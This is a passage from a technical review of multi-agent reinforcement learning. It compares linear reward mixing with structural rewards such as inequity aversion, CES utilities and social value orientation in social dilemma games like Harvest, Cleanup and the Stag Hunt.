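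The reason is visible when each outcome is plotted as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. Maximising a weighted sum then means sliding a straight line outward until it touches the last available point. Mutual cooperation, at (10, 10), now lies just below the line joining the sacrifice outcome to the outcome where the same player defects against a cooperator, so a line sliding outward at any angle touches one of those two points last. An efficient outcome is called supported if some weighted sum selects it and unsupported if none does, as with mutual cooperation here.

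Mutual cooperation is always supported in the standard symmetric dilemmas, because the condition 2R > T + S gives it the highest total payoff. The objection matters more for games such as Escape Room, where the highest total requires unequal payoffs.

It also assumes that a single weighted sum determines the joint outcome. Independent learners each maximise their own sum, and they can reach an outcome that no common sum would select. Take T = 5, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 1. Mutual cooperation is unsupported here, because taking turns at exploiting each other averages 3.5. Yet if each agent puts weight w = 0.8 on the other's points, cooperating is always better than defecting. Against a cooperator it is worth 3 rather than 2.6, and against a defector 4.4 rather than 1. Both agents cooperate because each values the other's points more than its own. In a symmetric game like this one, independent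 learners reach an unsupported outcome only when w is above 1/2.

### Randomising and taking turns

The usual reply is that agents don't have to stick to one outcome. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes mixture policies, which pick one of several fixed policies at random. The average results of a mixture lie on the straight line between the results of its parts, so randomising fills the dents in the set of average outcomes and makes it convex. In the game with 31, a player facing a cooperator can sacrifice one third of the time and defect otherwise. That player then averages 10 and the other averages 10.3, which is at least as good for both as mutual cooperation.

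Taking turns can do the same without randomness. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example by D. J. White in which three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the discount factor is above 0.5, alternating between the first two actions is better for both objectives than always choosing the third. At a discount factor of 0.9, alternating gives discounted returns of 15.8 and 14.2, while always choosing the third gives 10 for each objective.

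Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, report a proof by Lu and colleagues that weighted sums can find every efficient policy if policies may be random. They also give an example where this fails for deterministic policies. The objection that weighted sums miss efficient outcomes therefore does not hold for average outcomes when a single controller can randomise.

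However, the reply has a weakness, because the fair mixture can be optimal under a weighted sum and still only tie with other policies. In the game with 31, sacrificing and defecting against a cooperator are equally good only at w ≈ 0.326, and at that weight the player is indifferent between sacrificing always, never or one third of the time. Qiu and colleagues argue more generally that the weights give little control over which efficient policy an agent learns. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a weighted sum always has an optimum at a corner of the frontier, while the optimum of a non-linear utility may lie inside one of its faces and require randomising in several states. An inequality-sensitive reward can therefore select a mixture that would only tie with other policies under a weighted sum.

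The convexity argument holds for a single controller, but separate learners also need some way to coordinate their choices. Suppose again that the agent that eats earns 10 and the one that cleans earns 0, but that both earn nothing if they choose the same job. If one coin toss assigns both jobs, each agent averages 5. If each agent tosses its own coin, they choose the same job half the time and each averages only 2.5. They may be able to take turns by using the time step or each other's positions as a signal.

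### When agents earn rewards at different steps

Linear mixing gives the same result whether a designer applies it at every step or to the final returns, because a weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums. Non-linear rewards don't have this property.

Consider two agents that never eat an apple at the same step, and apply inequity aversion to each step separately. An agent gains 1 − β for every apple it eats and loses α for every apple the other eats, even if it is far ahead overall. Its total is

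$$(1-\beta)\,R_i - \alpha R_j,$$

which is a fixed-weight sum with a negative weight on the other agent. A step-by-step CES reward with equal weights has a similar defect. Every apple is worth the same to both agents, whoever eats it, so the reward is just linear mixing with w = 1/2, scaled down. In both cases, the reward loses the structure that was supposed to distinguish it.

A two-step example shows what this does to turn-taking. In each step, one agent can earn 10 while the other earns nothing, or both can earn 4. The table gives the value of four plans, with w = 1/2, ρ = 0.5 and no discounting:

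| Plan | Weighted sum | CES at each step | CES of returns, averaged over episodes | CES of average returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent earns 10 twice | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The agents take turns | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| A coin decides who earns 10 twice | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Both earn 4 twice | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The step-by-step CES (constant elasticity of substitution) reward treats taking turns as just as unequal as giving everything to one agent. The plan with the lowest total return ranks first under that reward. Taking turns ranks first when the agents compare returns over the whole episode.

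Ivanov and colleagues make the same point with a reward equal to the smallest payoff in the group. If only one agent can earn a reward at each step, the smallest payoff is always zero, so the agents have no incentive to alternate. This matches their results in Harvest, where agents trained on the smallest reward at each step performed poorly. Agents trained on the smallest expected return collected slightly fewer apples than agents that maximised the sum, but shared them more evenly.

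The fading totals that Hughes and colleagues compare are one remedy. Each agent's total, or trace, follows this rule:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

Here λ helps set how fast older rewards fade, and every agent can observe everyone's trace. In the turn-taking plan, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, step-by-step penalties leave both agents with −5, which is worse than earning nothing. With traces that keep 90% of their value per step, the agent that goes first ends with 4 and the other with −0.5. Comparing whole-episode returns would give both 10. Traces help, but the agents are still penalized for inequality that the next turn will remove.

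Traces also change the effect of β, because a lead is penalized at every step until it fades. If nobody else eats in the meantime, the total penalty for a lead of one apple is β/(1 − γλ), before discounting. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If traces kept 95% of their value per step, that β would produce a total penalty equal to the whole apple. Thresholds for β from one-shot games therefore can't be applied directly to games with traces.

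Wei and colleagues instead calculate the CES reward from the agents' returns and use the result in the policy update. Their agents compare only future rewards. Wei and colleagues argue that agents that react to past outcomes have trouble in highly random environments. But their own agents ignore what each has already earned. After the first step of the turn-taking plan, the remaining rewards are 0 and 10, which a CES agent values at 2.5. It values earning 4 each more highly, so an agent that has just taken 10 would rather split the next reward than let the other have its turn.

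Roijers and colleagues show why past rewards matter with a choice between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5), where the aim is to maximise the smaller total. If the totals so far are (3, 3), the first option is better. If they are (5, 0), the second is better, because it brings both totals to 5. An agent that sees only the current state cannot make the right choice in both cases. Most learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a policy into the next reward and the value of everything after it. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that this split fails when a non-linear utility applies to the whole return. One remedy is to let the agent also observe the rewards earned so far.

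Negative returns cause another problem for the CES reward, since fractional powers of negative numbers are generally not real numbers. Wei and colleagues apply the formula to gains and losses separately and subtract the second result from the first. This reverses the preference for equality when there are only losses. With equal weights and ρ = 0.5, losses of 10 and 0 are worth −2.5, but losses of 5 each are worth −5, so the agent prefers that one agent bear the whole loss. Cleaning carries no penalty in Cleanup, so this matters less there than in a game that penalizes work.

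Even a plain sum is sensitive to timing if agents can leave an episode early. Ivanov and colleagues describe a game in which each agent loses 1 when its own episode ends. If the agents share rewards at each step, the one that leaves first never receives the penalty for the other's exit, so each has a reason to leave first. Summing the agents' full expected returns removes that incentive.

### Fair episodes and fair averages

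The last two columns of the table differ only for the coin toss. Every episode in that plan is completely unequal, but each agent earns 10 on average. The two columns correspond to two different objectives:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u(R_1,\dots,R_N)\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad u\left(\mathbb{E}[R_1],\dots,\mathbb{E}[R_N]\right)$$

The expected utility of the return applies the utility to each episode's return and then averages, whereas the utility of the expected return averages the returns first. The two are identical for a weighted sum. For a concave utility, such as a CES reward with ρ below 1 and non-negative returns, the utility of the expected return is never lower, because it ignores inequality that cancels out over many episodes. *AETDICE* (2026) describes a concave utility of the expected return as promoting balance "at the expectation level".

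In *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues recommend the first objective when a single run matters and the second when the average over many runs matters. They use the second because their agents interact repeatedly. In Escape Room, the choice of objective largely determines whether rotation has any value. The best episode always leaves some agents at the lever, so an agent that weights everyone equally gains nothing from rotation under the first objective. Under the second, rotation makes the expected returns equal and is worth more than fixed roles.

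In papers on fairness in social dilemmas, Wei and colleagues average the utility of each sampled episode, which matches the first objective when they count returns from the start. Ivanov and colleagues instead apply their welfare function to expected returns, and Xu and colleagues apply logarithms to expected returns. Two groups of agents with the same utility formula could therefore learn different divisions of work.

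*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the differences with three workers who must do three tasks of varying toxicity each day for a month. When the utility applied to each day's exposure, the learned policy mostly kept workers on the tasks that suited their skills. By the paper's figures, ignoring random variation, this exposes the most skilled worker to about 525 units a month, above the limit of 400. With the expected utility of monthly exposure, the policy rotated the workers and kept all three near the limit. With the utility of average exposure, it protected the two more experienced workers and sacrificed the third.

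The experiment used only three random seeds and a different learning algorithm for each objective, so the algorithms may explain part of the difference. The sacrifice also depends on the shape of the utility. Each worker's utility follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Once a worker's exposure is far above the limit, giving that worker the most toxic task hardly lowers their utility and benefits the others. A non-linear reward of this shape can therefore favour a sacrifice just as a weighted sum can.

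## Experiments that vary the weight on others' rewards

The most direct test of linear mixing is to raise the weight on others' rewards and see whether selfish learners start to cooperate. Researchers have done this in games ranging from a 2 × 2 Stag Hunt to seven-agent versions of Harvest and Cleanup. Cooperation usually improves, but sometimes only because the added weight makes a good policy easier to learn, without changing which policy is best.

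### Prosocial agents in Stag Hunts

Peysakhovich and Lerer asked what a designer can achieve by controlling only one agent of a pair in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017). Their prosocial agent mixes rewards linearly, and their experiments compare w = 0 with w = 0.5. They avoided higher weights because an agent that values the other's reward above its own may give up more reward than the other gains.

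Selfish learners often fail to reach the cooperative equilibrium of a Stag Hunt. In the matrix version of the experiment, hunting together gives each agent a reward of 2, foraging gives 1 whatever the other does, and hunting alone gives g, which Peysakhovich and Lerer varied. If g = −1, a selfish agent hunts only if it believes the other will hunt with a probability of at least two thirds. With w = 0.5, this threshold falls to one third, because the agent now values the average of both agents' rewards. Hunting alone is then worth 0 instead of −1, and foraging while the other hunts is worth 0 instead of 1.

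One prosocial agent can change what both agents do. It hunts in situations where a selfish agent would forage, so its partner comes to expect more hunting and eventually hunts too. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting grows with either agent's weight, and that above some weight joint hunting is the only outcome learning can settle on. In their matrix game, the threshold formula for replies to a defector gives a weight of 1, because a forager earns 1 whether or not the other agent hunts. A prosocial agent with w = 0.5 should therefore make joint hunting more likely without guaranteeing it. Their experiments matched this prediction, and one prosocial agent did almost as well as two.

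In groups of five, each agent chose one action and played it against all its neighbours in a network. Making one agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt when that agent was at the centre and linked all the others, but had little effect when every agent played every other.

Prosocial rewards did not solve a related game in which a project depends on its weakest contributor. Five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each earns a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort. The agents coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium even when all five were prosocial and the multiple was high. An agent that works harder than the weakest member lowers its own payoff and raises nobody else's, so concern for others gives it no reason to be the first to increase its effort.

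Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of agents on a 5 × 5 grid. In one game, agents earn 5 each for reaching a stag together, lose g for reaching it alone, and earn 1 for each plant. In another, which they call Harvest but which is not the commons game described earlier, a young plant gives 1 to the agent that picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 to each agent. Making one agent prosocial helped in the plant game but made little difference in the stag game. They attribute the difference to exploration. Agents moving at random often come across mature plants, and once one agent waits for plants to mature, the other easily learns to wait too. The stag chases the nearest agent, so early in training that agent usually meets the stag alone and learns to avoid it, even if the agent is prosocial.

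Stag Hunts are a favourable case for prosocial agents because all players agree on the best outcome. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that in a social dilemma, a partner may exploit a lone prosocial agent.

### Mixing a preference with a shared task

A weighted sum can also help when there is no conflict over payoffs. In *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020) gave each agent the sum of a reward for the group's task and a reward for acting in its own preferred style, but no share of another agent's individual reward. Ivanov and colleagues cite this work when they describe training on a mixture of selfish and social rewards as the simplest way to balance the two.

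The preference reward comes from demonstrations. Each agent first learns to imitate a preferred policy, and a second algorithm infers a reward that would lead to that policy. The weight α on the shared task reward can differ between agents. Durugkar and colleagues derive a threshold for α much like the one for greed. If leaving the team's best action raises an agent's preference reward by 1 and lowers the task reward by 3, the agent stays with the team's action when α exceeds 1/4.

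"Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" tests agents whose reward is a weighted sum of the shared task reward and a reward for their own preferences. It uses two tasks. In the first, four predators on a 10 × 10 grid must surround one prey on all sides. In the second, four agents each play a note at every step, and only 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations are valid chords. For most sets of agent preferences tested, the team did best at the shared task when its agents kept some weight on their own preferences.

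Searching over the weights produced large gains. In the predator task, the best weights on the shared reward were 0.15, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.35, and the team caught the prey in 17.68 steps on average, less than half the time of the strongest baseline. In the chord task, weights of 0.98, 0.69, 0.95 and 0.49 led to a score more than three times that of agents trained on the task reward alone. These are the best results of 34 and 29 trials respectively, so chance may account for part of the margin. Durugkar and colleagues also describe the task-only agents as having no previous preferences, which suggests that these agents lacked the head start that imitation gave the others.

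Three of the four preferred policies in the predator task could already catch the prey, so the preference reward gave useful guidance long before the first capture. The experiment shows that the weights that train a team best can differ from those that match its objective. It provides little evidence about how much weight a selfish agent needs to put on others' rewards before it will cooperate.

### The self-interest level

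Willis and colleagues have tried to measure that weight. Their self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while reward exchange still resolves the dilemma. The exchange is the equal transfer described earlier, so the share kept, s, is 1 − w. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperation becomes dominant at w = 0.4, so the self-interest level is 0.6. A low level means agents must give away most of their reward to resolve the dilemma. The lowest possible level for n agents is 1/n, where every agent weights all rewards equally.

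A Markov game has too many policies to list and compare by payoff, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the self-interest level by training agents. They start with a single agent and add others one at a time, so the agents learn how the environment works before they face a full group. They then lower s in steps and keep training the same policies. The estimate is the largest s at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total at any s. This is a demanding test because the agents start with selfish policies and have to leave an established selfish equilibrium.

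They applied the method to versions of Harvest and Cleanup with seven agents and episodes of 2,000 steps, using five random seeds. In Harvest, groups of two to four agents preserved the apples without any exchange, but with five to seven agents the apples ran out. A larger group spreads the cost of overharvesting over more agents, while the agent that takes an apple still keeps all of it. The results around the two thresholds were:

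| Share kept (s) | Weight on others (w) | Harvest: mean total (standard deviation) | Cleanup: mean total (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.54 | 208 (231) | not listed |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 0.71 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 0.78 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | 0.82 | not listed | 4,313 (504) |

Willis and colleagues estimate the self-interest level at 0.29 to 0.33 in Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 in Cleanup. At the lower ends of those ranges, an agent's own reward counts 2.5 times as much as any other agent's in Harvest and twice as much in Cleanup. Agents therefore have to give away about 70% of their rewards, but they don't have to value everyone equally.

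The Harvest threshold is quite clear, since the total nearly doubles between s = 0.33 and s = 0.29 and varies much less across seeds. The Cleanup threshold is less certain. The total at s = 0.29 counts as worse because its p-value of 0.06 is below the cutoff of 0.1 that Willis and colleagues chose. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, the Cleanup estimate would rise to the same range as Harvest's. Policies at lower values of s had also trained for longer, because the same agents trained at each value in turn, from highest to lowest.

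A second experiment avoided that problem by training new groups at a fixed s, starting from policies that had learned the game alone. Agents trained at the estimated level learned to cooperate and did better than agents trained on the full team reward, while agents that kept their whole reward did not learn to cooperate. Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping more of its own reward makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions led to reward. Groups that kept slightly more than the estimated level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. Agents therefore need a higher weight on others' rewards to escape a selfish equilibrium than to avoid one.

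The estimates also depend on how well the algorithm can learn. In Harvest, seven agents with reward exchange collected less than a single agent did alone. At s = 1/7, where all seven share one objective, they would do better if six stayed out of the way and one harvested. The method treats a group as fully cooperative if it does as well as the best group that training produced, even though that group can perform much worse than the best possible one.

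In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, some agents failed to cooperate even though they had no conflict of interest. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 split among all five agents. Reward exchange slightly reduced the total reward. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent gains in the long run by eating green ones, because others will later eat green ones too. Agents trained without the gradual introduction of other players missed this and ate almost only red mushrooms. They lacked a way to learn about delayed rewards, which could be mistaken for a lack of concern for others.

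### Transferring reward and adding reward

Reward exchange moves reward between agents without changing the total. Linear mixing with the same w for every agent also leaves the total unchanged. If each of two agents instead receives its own reward plus k times the other's, their total reward is multiplied by 1 + k, and the extra reward does not come from the game.

The total mixed reward can also differ from the total original reward when agents use different weights. Suppose one agent puts a weight of w = 0.5 on the other's reward and the other agent is selfish. Their mixed rewards add up to half of the first agent's reward plus one and a half times the second's. The lone prosocial agent in the Stag Hunt experiments is an example. It has a different objective but receives no reward transfer from any other agent.

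A designer can set rewards to any number in a simulation, but not when the reward is something that agents own, such as money. Willis and colleagues object that reward shaping often leaves the source of the additional reward unexplained, and that self-interested agents may have no reason to adopt the new motive. Agents can, however, benefit from agreeing in advance to transfer some of their reward to each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, two agents that each hand over slightly more than 40% of their reward will both cooperate and end up with 3 each, instead of 1.

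Transfers also change how much reward each agent ends up with. In a recorded Cleanup run from the 2025 experiments, one agent became a full-time cleaner and ate no apples. Suppose a group with one such cleaner earned 4,613, the average total at s = 0.25, and the other six agents ate equal shares. After transfers, the cleaner would have about 577 and each of the others about 673. Under linear mixing without a transfer, the agents could learn the same behaviour, but the cleaner would have nothing. Equality would be 0.86 in both cases when measured on the original payoffs, and 0.98 when measured on the payoffs after a transfer.

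### Learning the weights

Instead of testing a list of weights, agents can adjust them as they learn. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, let each agent decide how to divide its reward among the group. If $A_{ji}$ is the share of agent j's reward that goes to agent i, then agent i learns from

$$\tilde r_i = \sum_j A_{ji}\, r_j.$$

Each agent divides its reward into non-negative shares that add up to 1, so the total reward stays the same. Agents begin by keeping 99% of their own reward. From time to time, an agent makes a small random change to its shares and trains with it for a while. If its return falls, it moves its shares in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves them as they were.

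The aim is to reduce the price of anarchy, which is the group's total loss in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest loss it could achieve. In one example, four drivers each need 65 minutes to reach their destination. A new shortcut tempts all of them and raises the time to 80 minutes, a price of anarchy of about 1.23. With D3C, the drivers' average times came close to the 65-minute optimum. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten players, where selfish learners end up with 10/9 of the lowest possible loss, D3C brought the ratio down to 1 across 1,000 runs. (Both experiments gave the agents exact gradients, which are not available in most reinforcement learning.)

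D3C also worked in Coins, a two-agent game on a 5 × 5 grid. An agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. With these payoffs, an agent no longer benefits from taking the other's coin once w exceeds 1/3. Agents with D3C came close to the returns of fully cooperative agents. In one run that Gemp and colleagues show in detail, the agents learned to cooperate, defected for a time, and then cooperated again. Both agents' weights moved back towards selfishness while they were defecting.

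In Cleanup, agents divided the work differently depending on how they were rewarded. When five agents all learned from the group's total reward, three always ate apples while the other two cleaned and earned nothing. With D3C, the agents took turns at both jobs and all had positive returns. They also earned more, individually and as a group, than agents that shared no reward.

Under D3C, each agent's reward at any given moment is a weighted sum, so turn-taking in Cleanup does not by itself show that agents have a reward that penalises inequality. A likely explanation is that D3C leaves each agent with enough self-interest to refuse to clean full-time, whereas an agent that values everyone's apples equally has no reason to refuse. Gemp and colleagues did not test this by fixing the weights at the values D3C reached, so adjusting the weights during training may also have contributed.

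### Weights that change with time, partner or situation

Linear mixing, as defined here, has fixed weights. Whether a method with variable weights still counts depends on what makes them vary.

If the weight depends only on training time, the mixing is still linear at each stage of training. Gemp and colleagues describe how OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2, mixed its rewards with a "team spirit" parameter that the developers raised by hand from 0.3 to 1. This raised w, the total weight on teammates' rewards, from 0.24 to 0.8, at which point all five rewards counted equally. Nothing the agents did in the game could change the weights. D3C adjusts its weights in response to results, but if they settle, the agents finish training with linear mixing.

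Weights can also depend on a partner's behaviour. In the LASE algorithm, agents give part of their reward to others and adjust how much each co-player receives according to how friendly its actions seem. An agent estimates this friendliness by comparing the return it expects after a co-player's actual action with the average return it would expect across the other actions that co-player might have taken.

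As a simplified example of such a dependence, suppose an agent uses w = 0.5 towards a cooperator and w = 0 towards a defector, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Its effective payoffs are then 3 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting against a defector. This makes the agent a conditional cooperator, which no fixed weight can do in this game. The payoffs equal those of an inequity-averse agent with β = 0.5 and α = 0. A weighting rule like this is a structural transformation, even though it uses a weighted sum at every step.

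Conflict-aware gradient adjustment, a method presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, leaves the reward alone and changes the policy update. Each agent has one gradient for its own return and another for the group's. (A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises a return fastest.) The method adjusts the balance between the two when they conflict. With a constant balance, it would be the same as linear mixing, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients:

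$$\nabla\big[(1-c)V_i + cV_{\text{group}}\big] = (1-c)\nabla V_i + c\,\nabla V_{\text{group}}$$

When the balance c depends on the conflict, no single weight describes all of training. The method changes the update, so it still isn't a structural transformation of the reward. If these agents do better than agents with a fixed weight, they may have followed a better path through training, and the policy they reach might also be optimal for some weighted sum of the rewards.

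### Private, pairwise and team rewards in Coopetition-Gym

Most of these experiments use a few games and one learning algorithm each. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) describes a much broader design, with 16 learning algorithms, 20 environments and seven random seeds. The environments have two to six agents, and at each step an agent chooses a number that sets how much it cooperates. Some environments represent business relationships, such as Samsung and Sony's joint venture to make LCD screens.

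The platform separates the payoffs an environment generates from the reward used to train each agent. Pant and Yu trained every algorithm in every environment with each of three rewards, for a total of 6,720 combinations of algorithm, environment, reward and seed. The private reward is the agent's own payoff. The integrated reward adds the other agents' payoffs, each multiplied by a weight for that pair of agents. The cooperative reward is the average payoff of the group. Because the payoff rules are the same in all three conditions, any difference in results must come from the reward or from how an algorithm handles it.

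The pairwise weights can be unequal. In the LCD environment, Sony's reward includes 0.86 times Samsung's payoff, while Samsung's includes 0.64 times Sony's, because Sony depended more on the venture. These weights correspond to w = 0.46 for Sony and w = 0.39 for Samsung. The team average for two agents corresponds to w = 0.5, so the integrated and cooperative rewards are close, especially for Sony. Half of the environments have only two agents. The contrast is greater in larger groups, where the team average puts more weight on others' rewards (w = 0.83 for six agents).

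The three conditions also differ in reward scale. If both firms earn the same payoff, Sony's integrated reward is 1.86 times its private reward, while its cooperative reward equals its private reward. Larger rewards can make training less stable, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the weight.

In 15 of the environments, the integrated reward may not be a weighted sum. Pant and Yu's general formula adds a term that depends on trust, loyalty or past reciprocity. This term is zero only in the five environments in the class with stable payoff structures. Elsewhere in the same document, they describe the integrated reward without this term. If the term is present, a difference between integrated and private rewards could come from the weight on others' rewards or from the dependence on history.

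Pant and Yu report that some training runs broke down numerically and produced undefined values. For algorithms with deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same situation, these breakdowns depended on which of the three rewards the agents used. Pant and Yu therefore report the fraction of valid results for each combination, and they tested one learning rate separately to isolate early breakdowns in environments with many agents. A breakdown shows that an algorithm was numerically unstable with that reward, but it is not evidence that the reward gave agents too little reason to cooperate.

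The same two authors produced the platform, the theory behind its environments and the evaluation, and they present their findings as illustrations of what the platform can do. The platform's design is well suited to showing whether a ranking of algorithms holds when the weight on others' rewards changes. It is less suited to comparing linear with structural rewards, because all three rewards are weighted sums where the history term is absent.

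### Other rewards that could give the same result

An experiment that varies only the weight can show that some weight is enough for cooperation in a particular game with a particular learning algorithm, but it cannot show that another form of reward would have done worse or that cooperation requires a weighted sum of rewards.

In the Stag Hunt, a finding that prosocial agents hunt more often than selfish ones fits both linear mixing and inequity aversion with a small α. With g = −1, a selfish agent prefers to hunt only if the chance that its partner will hunt is above two thirds. Linear mixing with w = 0.5 lowers this threshold to one third. Inequity aversion with β = 0.5 and α = 0 lowers it to one half, because an agent that forages while its partner hunts alone is penalized for being ahead. Inequity-averse agents with these values should therefore also reach joint hunting more often than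 selfish ones. Raising α to 1 returns the threshold to two thirds, because a lone hunter is then also penalized for being behind.

The thresholds in Harvest and Cleanup also don't show how linear mixing differs from a structural reward. Groups began to cooperate reliably when agents gave the others about 70% of the weight, but Willis and colleagues trained no agents with a structural reward in those games. Such agents might have reached the same total while keeping more of their own reward, or divided the cleaning differently. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to train additive and inequity-averse agents in the same game.

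## Experiments with rewards that are not weighted sums

Structural rewards have produced cooperation in Cleanup, Harvest and several other games where selfish agents fail. The studies that introduced these rewards mostly compared them with selfish agents or with each other. None included a linear mixer with a tuned weight, so the studies do not show whether a weighted sum would also have worked.

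### Aversion to being ahead and to being behind

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues separately tested aversion to being ahead and aversion to being behind in groups of five agents. The agents compared running totals of reward in which older rewards counted less. An agent that dislikes being ahead gains less from free riding, while one that dislikes being behind has a reason to fine free riders.

| | Averse to being ahead | Averse to being behind |
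|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large gain in collective return | No gain |
| Harvest | Small gain | Larger gain, even with one such agent in five |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty for being ahead most quickly by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others. Two of the five agents came to clean large amounts of waste. Aversion to being behind didn't help, because fining other agents doesn't clean the river. In Harvest, the layout of apples changes so fast that being ahead is a poor guide to whether an agent is overharvesting, but other agents can fine it just after it has taken too much.

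With α = 5 in a group of five, an agent that is four apples behind one other agent loses 5 reward at every step until the gap closes or fades, while issuing a fine directly reduces its reward by only 1. One such agent was enough to make the group harvest sustainably. The fines also removed a lot of reward, so collective return rose by less than the number of apples eaten.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that inequity-averse groups reached a collective reward of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. Yang and colleagues report about 250 in Cleanup after 160 million training steps. The agents in the social influence paper beat its reference scores in both games with a reward for changing what other agents do, which uses no information about the others' rewards. A high collective return alone therefore does not show that agents'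 reward functions take others' rewards into account.

Much of the benefit of inequity aversion came from penalizing agents early, and the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. Linear mixing provides no such early penalty. When an agent with a linearly mixed reward takes an apple that it should have left to help other apples regrow, its reward rises by 1 − w immediately, and the group's loss comes much later. A structural reward could therefore do better in training than any weighted sum, even if some weighted sum makes the same policy optimal.

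A calculation in their appendix suggests why aversion to being ahead works only when most agents in the group have it. Suppose that in the short run every defector receives d and every cooperator receives c, with d > c. A defector's lead over the group average is then d − c times the share of cooperators, so its penalty is small when few agents cooperate. Cooperating yields more than defecting only when that share exceeds 1/β, which requires a β above 1. Fading totals made a β as low as 0.05 effective.

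Hughes and colleagues also give two reasons for not using agents that maximise the group's total reward as a baseline. Such a reward assumes the altruism they wanted to explain, and it rewards agents for events they did not cause, a problem that grows with group size. These objections are strongest for the full team reward (w = 0.8 for five agents) and weaker at lower weights, but the study did not test linear mixing at any weight.

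Three smaller games in the same paper come closer to distinguishing the two kinds of reward. Two agents sit in separate rooms, and one of them has a button:

- In Give apples, the agent with more apples can add some to the other's room at no cost to itself.
- In Dictate apples, one agent starts with all the apples and can send those it has not eaten to the other.
- In Take apples, the agent with fewer apples can remove the other's remaining ones.

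Selfish agents had no reason to press the button, and they behaved accordingly. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it significantly more often in Give apples and Dictate apples, and agents averse to being behind pressed it in Take apples.

Each of these results fits some weighted sum. An agent with any positive w has a reason to give when giving is free, one with w above 1/2 has a reason to hand over its own apples, and one with a negative w has a reason to remove the other agent's apples. No fixed weight fits an agent that gives when it is ahead and destroys when it is behind, but Hughes and colleagues tested the two aversions in different agents. In Dictate apples, the timing of the press would also help distinguish inequity aversion from a weighted sum. An agent with w above 1/2 should send the apples immediately, while an inequity-averse agent should eat some first.

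### A target angle instead of a weight

The SVO agents of McKee and colleagues aim for a particular ratio between the others' average reward and their own. The ratio is expressed as an angle, and the agent pays a penalty for missing its target:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad u_i = r_i - \kappa\,\left|\theta^{\text{target}} - \theta\right|$$

The constant κ sets the strength of the penalty. McKee and colleagues call it w, but it is not the weight on others' rewards. At a target angle of 0°, the agent's goal is to get all the reward itself. At 45° the goal is equal shares, and at 90° it is for the others to get everything. As in inequity aversion, the penalty uses running totals of reward in which older rewards count for less.

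A weighted sum that uses the angle to set w is also called SVO, but it can lead to quite different behaviour from a reward based on a target angle. Suppose an agent with a target of 90° has 10 points. As the others' average rises from 0 to 10, the observed angle moves from 0° to 45°. The next 10 points move it to 63°, and the next 10 to 72°. A weighted sum would value all three gains equally. If the agent has no points, the angle reaches 90° as soon as the others have any, so the agent has no further reason to help them, despite its altruistic target. The agent also still counts its own reward in full, whereas a linear mixer with w = 1 ignores it.

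The penalty doesn't depend on the size of the rewards either, so agents that earn one point each meet a 45° target as well as agents that earn 300 each.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with the apples in separate patches. For each game, they trained twelve uniform populations, with four at each of three target angles. They also trained 80 mixed populations, whose angles varied around means from 15° to 75° with standard deviations of about 6° to 11°. The results below are averages after training:

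| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

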